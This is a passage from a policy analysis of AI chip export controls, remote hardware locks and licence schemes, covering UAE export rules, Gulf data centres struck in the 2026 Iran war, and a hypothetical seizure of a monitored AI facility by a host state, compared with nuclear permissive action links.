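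The industry association may also have been right, because a feasible method can still be untested on the scale a law would require. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, except near a border, but not the building.

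By July 2026 members of Congress were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The final text had not appeared by 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law if it stays in the package.

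One of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. China then could not legally buy the best American chips, even with a lock.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would go further than location checks. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. That would be much closer to a lock, and a foreign buyer who had dismissed talk of American kill switches would have to take that talk more seriously.

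### What the United States kept in the Emirates

The UAE wanted American chips badly enough to accept conditions on them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the export of 35,000 Blackwell processors to G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi one. That was enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, but G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Commerce attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and reportedly approved the exports only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that some Emirati companies had developed their own programmes to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion.

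These conditions came with export licences, which give permission to ship a product. Unlike the signed licence in Petrie's designs, an export licence does not affect whether a chip works after it arrives.

A new rule took effect on 10 July 2026, and the US government published it four days later as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Just Security describes it as lifting the restrictions on the UAE's chip purchases, but the text is narrower. Commerce still requires export licences for advanced chips going to the UAE, with exemptions for these recipients:

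- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies in general or government contractors.
- G42 and a related company, Core42. Their exemption ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce gives notice otherwise. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply for approval. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define what becoming American means.
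- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The exemption for the armed forces matters most for seizure. A government that can buy its own chips has less reason to seize someone else's, but it can also use its own without US permission.

The United States can still let G42's exemption lapse, and it enforces rules on what exempt buyers do with the chips and whom they serve. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE. In July, Just Security raised the concern that Chinese companies would find it easier to use data centres in the UAE remotely, because the limits on remote use had been conditions of the old export licences. In November, Commerce partly closed that gap. It now requires an export licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison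 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement probably covers G42 too, since the July exemptions do not override restrictions on how buyers use the chips.

All of these controls apply to companies and future deliveries. If the Emirati government took over a data centre, the United States could refuse to send more chips and punish the companies involved, but the chips already there would keep running. Refusing new deliveries would hurt more as the seized chips became obsolete, but that would take years, and a host that wanted to train one particular model might finish sooner.

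### Iranian missiles and American protection

Iranian attacks soon became a more immediate danger to the Gulf data centres than seizure. During the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026, data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among the first targets of Iranian drones and missiles. Just Security reports that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the UAE's best-known data-centre project, Stargate UAE.

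Some observers had speculated that Gulf states were buying so much American AI technology partly to secure American protection. The war made that look like a poor strategy, because Iran attacked the Gulf monarchies to pressure Washington. The UAE has been a US "Major Defense Partner" since 2024, but that is a framework for military cooperation, not a treaty obliging the United States to defend it.

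The strikes also weakened the commercial argument for building there. Just Security estimates that, before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. Its model adds six months of delay, 10 per cent to construction costs other than computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment. Under these modest assumptions, returns in the UAE are likely to fall below those in the United States. Companies may therefore put fewer chips in the Gulf whatever the export rules allow, which would leave host states with fewer chips to seize.

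### Why allies accepted locks on American bombs

NATO hosts never owned the weapons, so they had less reason than chip buyers to object to locks. The locks only stopped a host from doing something it had already agreed not to do. A chip buyer owns the AI chip and expects to run it at any time, so a lock takes away an ability the buyer has paid for.

The bombs also came with American troops and a commitment to defend the host, while a chip buyer usually gets no such commitment. In 1962, officials in Washington worried more that allies would resent losing the warheads than that they would resent the locks.

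Pakistan is a better comparison for a chip buyer because it owned its weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials reportedly considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan. Legal restrictions were an obstacle, and Pakistan reportedly feared that American parts in its warheads could contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable them. The United States instead helped Pakistan guard its arsenal, reportedly by supplying training and equipment.

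Pakistan would presumably have held the codes itself, so the arrangement would not openly have required American permission to use the weapons. Pakistan still distrusted a device whose inner workings only the Americans fully understood. China's suspicion of the H20 was similar. In both cases the buyer feared a kill switch that nobody had publicly shown to exist, and having its own code or key would not have removed that fear. A buyer would also need to inspect the lock or help design it.

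The table compares who owns the equipment with who can stop it.

| Equipment | Owner | Who guards it | Whose permission it needs to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bombs in NATO countries | United States | American troops, on the host's territory | The United States |
| American companies' chips in the UAE | The company | Presumably company staff and Emirati police | The owner's |
| G42's chips in the UAE | G42 | Presumably company staff and Emirati police | The owner's |
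| Chips with Petrie's licences | The buyer | The buyer and the host state | The releasing authority's |
| Pakistani warheads | Pakistan | Pakistan | Pakistan's |

A lock might meet the least resistance where an American company owns the chips, as in the second row. Amazon or Microsoft could lock its own chips in Abu Dhabi without asking an Emirati buyer to give anything up, much as the United States locked its own bombs. The Emirati government might still object if its hospitals or ministries relied on those chips. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will come to own most of G42. That would bring G42's chips closer to the position of Amazon's or Microsoft's, but American shareholders could not physically stop anyone from seizing them.

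### The price of access, and the pull of rivals

The main argument for locks is that they could allow sales that Washington would otherwise refuse. In 1962, the prospect of PALs similarly made it easier for Kennedy to send more warheads to Europe. A country that cannot get advanced chips might well prefer locked ones to none, especially if they came with long-term licences and the lock did not interfere with ordinary work.

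Buyers have already accepted milder conditions than a remote lock in return for access to chips. The UAE took chips with reporting requirements attached. In Southeast Asia, Nvidia reportedly made cloud providers join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). But monitoring does little harm to an honest buyer, whereas a lock could shut down its data centre because of a political dispute or a clerical error. Buyers' acceptance of monitoring is therefore only weak evidence that they would accept a lock.

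Buyers can also offer something other than a lock in return for chips. The UAE agreed to match its investments at home with investments in American data centres. Just Security argues that the United States got little in return for the July rule, with no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. It also points to business ties between President Trump's family and G42's royal owner. Other buyers may not get such favourable terms, but Just Security expects Israel and Saudi Arabia to seek a similar arrangement. Persuading them to accept a lock would be difficult when the UAE did not have to accept one.

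Critics argue that locks would drive customers to other suppliers. Reber warned that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". A state that fears being cut off can buy Chinese chips or develop its own. If it does, the United States loses both the lock and its influence over future deliveries.

There is some evidence that buyers want alternatives. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investor, recently increased its stake in a Paris data centre whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in a French quantum-computing firm. A Just Security article describes both investments as attempts to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. However, neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia faced a chip lock at the time, so they had other reasons to diversify.

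Export rules alone give buyers such a reason. Commerce filed its November rule on the 16th, and it took effect on the 19th, so affected buyers had three days' notice. Besides limiting remote access, the rule introduced export licensing for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American companies. A lock would make such a change far more serious, because Washington could disable the chips a buyer already had as well as block the next delivery.

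How many customers a lock would drive away depends mostly on how good the alternatives are. Many buyers will probably accept a lock if American chips are far ahead, but if the gap is small, even a modest risk of a shutdown could lead them to buy elsewhere. China is the buyer least likely to accept a lock held by Washington alone, because it has both the strongest objections to American control and the best prospects of making its own chips. It might be more willing to accept a lock under an agreement in which it also signed the licences.

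The United States could most easily ask for a lock before it delivered the chips. After delivery, an owner could refuse the firmware update that added licensing, and Washington's main leverage would be the threat to withhold the next shipment. The next natural time to ask G42 is April 2027, when its exemption is due to expire, but by then it may already have received many chips without locks.

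## What would happen if a host state seized a monitored AI facility

Nobody has built a monitored AI facility yet, so this case is hypothetical. A host state has joined an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025. A private company on its territory runs a monitored facility of 100,000 H100-class chips, worth about $3 billion at 2025 prices. The host's government then expels the foreign inspectors and sends in soldiers.

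The chips in this example have a lock like Petrie's, so they stop working unless someone outside the country keeps renewing their licences. The draft does not require such a lock. Scher and colleagues mention licences that need several parties' approval only as an optional way to make leaving the agreement harder.

### What the draft agreement provides

Under the draft, companies would still own their chips and could keep running existing AI models. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

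Inspectors would monitor each facility continuously, using tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The draft also allows for equipment that would let the agreement's Executive Council disable chips remotely. But the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus, so either government could block the council from disabling its country's chips.

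A member that suspects a breach first makes a complaint. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions, order the state to give up hardware or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing the chips and military strikes on them. Any member may take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that another state is working towards superintelligence. The draft treats unauthorised training above the limits as having that aim. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first, but states can skip them in an emergency.

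A state can leave the agreement lawfully by giving 12 months' notice. During that time it must send its large clusters out of the country or destroy them under supervision. A government that expels the inspectors and keeps the chips has not left lawfully.

### What the last licence leaves

The releasing authority can refuse to issue another licence but cannot revoke the current one. If each chip is rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second and the host achieves 40 per cent of that rate, the facility performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The table shows how much computation the host could do in different periods.

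| Time | Operations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10²² | The draft requires approval and monitoring above this level |
| 42 minutes | 10²³ | The draft's limit on further training of models that predate the agreement |
| 7 hours | 10²⁴ | The draft's limit on any training run |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Slightly more than the training of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model in 2025 |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 24 times the draft's limit |
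| 1 year | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | About 1,300 times the draft's limit |

A host that planned the seizure would presumably act just after a renewal, when it had a full licence. A one-day licence would let it run three and a half times as much computation as the draft's training limit allows. To keep the host below that limit, a licence would have to last less than seven hours, or less than three with the faster arithmetic and higher efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume in their example. Petrie suggests licences of several days, and a three-day licence would allow about 10²⁵ operations.

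These figures assume that the authority bases the allowance on the chips' normal efficiency. If it instead allowed enough operations for a full day at rated speed, the host would have 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations left and could take two and a half days to use them.

A model trained past the limit would not necessarily be dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low, and estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss a limit of 10²⁵, which the host would reach in just under three days. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals with limits of 10²⁷, which would take about nine and a half months to reach.

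However, better training methods let each operation achieve more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for another year, one day's leftover computing could achieve as much as about 10²⁵ operations could at the start of the year. The draft would restrict research to slow this trend, but a host preparing to break the agreement might ignore the restrictions.

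A one-day licence therefore seems tolerable, but a week-long one is much harder to defend. Chips with no lock would give the host another 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations every day. If the lock held, a one-day licence would reduce the host's total over a year by a factor of 365.

### The first hour

The models already stored at the facility might be the most valuable thing the host could seize. According to Scher and colleagues, modern models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. At one byte per weight, a model with one trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 25 gigabits a second could copy in a little over five minutes.

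Once the host has a copy of the model, the lock on the seized chips does little to stop the host from using it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, just about enough to hold the model. The draft allows clusters of that size outside monitored facilities, so the host could run the stolen model on chips it already legally had. Such a cluster could serve far fewer users than the seized facility, but a government might need only a few.

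Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to prevent model weights from leaving a data centre. FlexHEG's encryption would probably work best against a host state, but the owner would have to encrypt the weights before the seizure, and every unencrypted copy elsewhere in the country would weaken this protection.

The first hour is also the best time for the defenders to act, because cutting the power before the soldiers reached the control room would leave the chips locked. But the operator's staff would probably be citizens of the host state and might face prison for obeying the inspectors. An inspector might not have access to the power switch and, until it was clear what was happening, might hesitate to shut down a facility that hospitals or businesses relied on.

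### The first week

The host could train a large model at the speed shown in the table only if the chips were connected for training. The draft allows limits on those connections, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. At 40 per cent efficiency, one group would need about 226 days to perform 10²⁴ operations.

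A host that seized a facility arranged like this would first have to reconnect nearly 800 groups, which might take days or weeks. A licence with an expiry date would probably run out before the work was done, but an allowance counted only in operations would not.

The host would have 36 hours to acknowledge a formal complaint and five days to explain itself. Chips without a lock could perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations by the first deadline and 1.7 × 10²⁵ by the second. Locked chips with a one-day licence would stop before the first deadline. If the other members trusted the lock, they could then debate sanctions or strikes without worrying that the chips were still running.

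They could also use satellites to get some idea of whether the lock was working, since a data centre using about 100 megawatts gives off enough heat to detect from space. If the site stayed hot well after the licence should have expired, the host had probably unlocked many of the chips or found some permitted use for them, whereas a drop in heat would suggest that most of the chips had stopped. A few hundred working chips would be much harder to detect. A seized nuclear bomb, by contrast, gives no outward sign of whether its lock has been defeated.

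The releasing authority could also stop renewing licences for other facilities in the host country. To avoid losing the rest of its computing capacity, the host would have to break the locks there too or persuade the authority to keep renewing the licences. This gives the authority a useful threat, but carrying it out would harm companies and users who had no part in the seizure.

### The first year

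If the chips had no lock, the host could exceed even the loosest proposed limits, 10²⁷ FLOP, within a year. Its progress with locked chips would depend on how many its engineers could unlock.

A single usable bomb could destroy a city, but a single unlocked chip would need about 79 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A few unlocked chips are therefore harmless by this measure, but about 80 could perform that many operations in one year. To keep the host below the draft's limit, the lock would have to hold on more than 99.9 per cent of the 100,000 chips.

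If the engineers unlocked ten chips a day and put each to work immediately, they would reach 10²⁴ operations after about 76 days, with roughly 760 chips running, and 2.3 × 10²⁵ after a year. A licence with a week left when they seized the facility would have given them about as much as that year of unlocking. Reaching 10²⁷ would take more than six and a half years at the same rate. The strength the lock needs therefore depends heavily on how much computing is dangerous, which nobody knows precisely.

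The lock might also have to hold for longer than a year. Ukraine took 25 months to negotiate a deal over the weapons it inherited, and it probably did not try seriously to break the codes.

A government would weigh these prospects before seizing anything. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) includes a simple model in which either of two states can break an agreement and start a race. In one case, winning is worth 1.5 times as much to a state as keeping the present balance of power, and breaking the agreement first gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both states in the agreement.

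If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 × 0.9, or about 1.01, which is slightly more than the value of 1 for keeping it. If a lock reduced the chance of winning from 75 to 65 per cent, the value of breaking the agreement would fall to about 0.88. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that even an imperfect lock could deter a seizure if it noticeably reduced the host's expected gain.

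### Who can still cut the power

Koopmanschap and Barten consider cutting the power a reliable last resort, but in this example the operator could do it only until the soldiers took over. After that, the host would control every ordinary way of cutting the power, because the local electricity company, which could also disconnect the building, would be under its authority.

Other states would have to use sabotage or force to stop the host from using the facility. Scher and colleagues point out that large data centres need electrical equipment that is easy to spot, such as transmission lines visible to satellites, so outsiders would know what to attack. If the host lost grid power, it could switch to generators, which kept Incirlik air base running for a week in 2016, although supplying 100 megawatts would be a much larger task.

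With Petrie's lock, even a brief interruption would end the chips' remaining allowance, whereas chips without a lock could start work again as soon as the host repaired the damage. Attackers would gain less from interrupting the chips later, when the only ones still running would be those the host already knew how to unlock.

Koopmanschap and Barten's claim therefore holds when a company cheats and its government still supports the agreement, but not when the government takes over the site. Besides sovereignty, they leave out who would run the system and how states would respond to a violation, both of which matter in a seizure. Cutting the power would be a dependable last resort against a host state only if someone did it in time and the chips then would not restart.

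### Why chips are harder to hold than bombs

A stored bomb stays locked until the president decides to use it, but AI chips are unlocked almost all the time because a data centre earns money only while they are working. Seizing a data centre is therefore like seizing a bomb after its custodians have entered the code, except that the chips' licence eventually expires. A PAL can protect a bomb from the first minute of a seizure, whereas the host state could use seized chips until their licence expired, a period that can be shortened but not eliminated.

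Evacuating chips is also much less practical than evacuating bombs. One transport aircraft could probably carry all the bombs thought to be at Incirlik, but 100,000 chips, at eight per server, would fill 12,500 servers. The draft gives a state that withdraws lawfully a year to remove or destroy its chips.

Seized chips would normally become less useful over time. Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years, so a lock that held for three years would protect a chip for most of its useful life. But the draft would prohibit research into better AI chips and allow the council to limit production. Newer chips would then improve very little, and the seized ones would stay competitive for longer. They would still wear out, and the host might struggle to get spare parts.

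Destroying a data centre is less dangerous to people nearby than blowing up nuclear weapons, which could scatter plutonium. Scher and colleagues expect that states could usually shut down a data centre without much collateral damage, even near a city. This makes a threat to strike a weak host more believable. Against China or the United States, the danger would be retaliation, and few governments would risk a nuclear war over one day's leftover computing.

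Scher and colleagues also suggest moving important AI equipment to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner's government left the agreement. The host's ability to seize the chips would then be part of the protection. This might work if the host had no AI ambitions of its own, but the owners would need to be sure that the host would confiscate or destroy the equipment only when the agreement allowed.

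### Who should sign the licences

Petrie and colleagues would allow a flexHEG chip's rules to be controlled by anyone from its owner to a quorum of states, meaning a minimum number that must agree. Licences require the same choice about who controls them, and that choice matters most when the host is one of the signatories.

A single state that signed the licences could respond to a seizure fastest, because it would not have to consult anyone. But it could also refuse licences over an unrelated trade dispute, and a thief would need to steal only its private key. If that state were also the host, it could sign its own licences, and the lock would not protect other countries.

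Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which a chip needs a licence from only one of several major states. This protects owners from political refusals, because a chip stops only if all of those states refuse. But the system would not stop a host state from using seized chips if the host, or a state friendly to it, could issue licences.

If the chips needed every signatory's approval to run, and the United States and China were both signatories, neither could keep a seized facility running alone. But each could also shut down the other's chips at any time. Aarne and Petrie see some value in this, because a country that was falling behind could use its veto to make the leading country slow down or share its technology.

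A state that had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign the authorisations that other states' chips need, leaving it with the only working chips. In the hypothetical seizure, a signatory whose engineers had unlocked the facility could use its veto to disable its rivals' data centres, which would be worse than having no locks.

A quorum reduces both risks. If three of five signatories had to sign, no single state could license a seized facility or shut down anyone else's. A thief would have to steal three keys instead of one, but a host that was a signatory would need only two more, which it could steal or get through alliances. Members of a small group could also collude. Aarne and Petrie give the example of three blocs that decide by majority, where any two could threaten to disable the third.

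The best protection against a signatory host would be for chips on its territory to reject its signature. Manufacturers could give each batch of chips a different set of accepted keys. Petrie recommends separate keys for different batches so that one theft would not unlock every chip. In his main design, however, the public key is permanently built into the circuit, so the manufacturer would have to know where each chip was going, and presumably nobody could replace a stolen key in chips already in use.

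An international body could sign for all the members, but it would still be subject to their disagreements. Under the draft agreement, each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. If refusing a licence counted as a decision, a host state on the council could veto the refusal. Licences would therefore have to expire unless the body renewed them, so that a deadlock would stop the chips. But this rule would also let either power stop chips anywhere by blocking renewals.

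Such a body would also take time to establish. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency did not have its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding.

Whoever signs the licences, computers would have to handle routine renewals, since officials could not consider 100,000 chips several times a day. If the computers kept signing until officials told them to stop, the host would keep receiving licences while the officials decided. If officials had to approve every renewal, an ordinary dispute could stop everyone's chips. A reasonable compromise would be to renew licences automatically as long as inspectors at the site regularly confirmed that they were still there. Expelling the inspectors would stop the renewals without a vote, although a host might instead detain them and force them to send the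 confirmation.

Aarne and Petrie propose letting a majority extend the existing rules when the full group temporarily cannot agree on new ones. A similar extension could keep licences running during an ordinary dispute, as long as a host that had expelled inspectors lost its vote.

A quorum that excluded the host, combined with short licences and automatic renewal, seems the safest of these arrangements. But it would be hard to negotiate, because the United States and China would each have to accept chips at home that they could not license themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist even for their basic agreement, under which each government would keep control of its own power switches.
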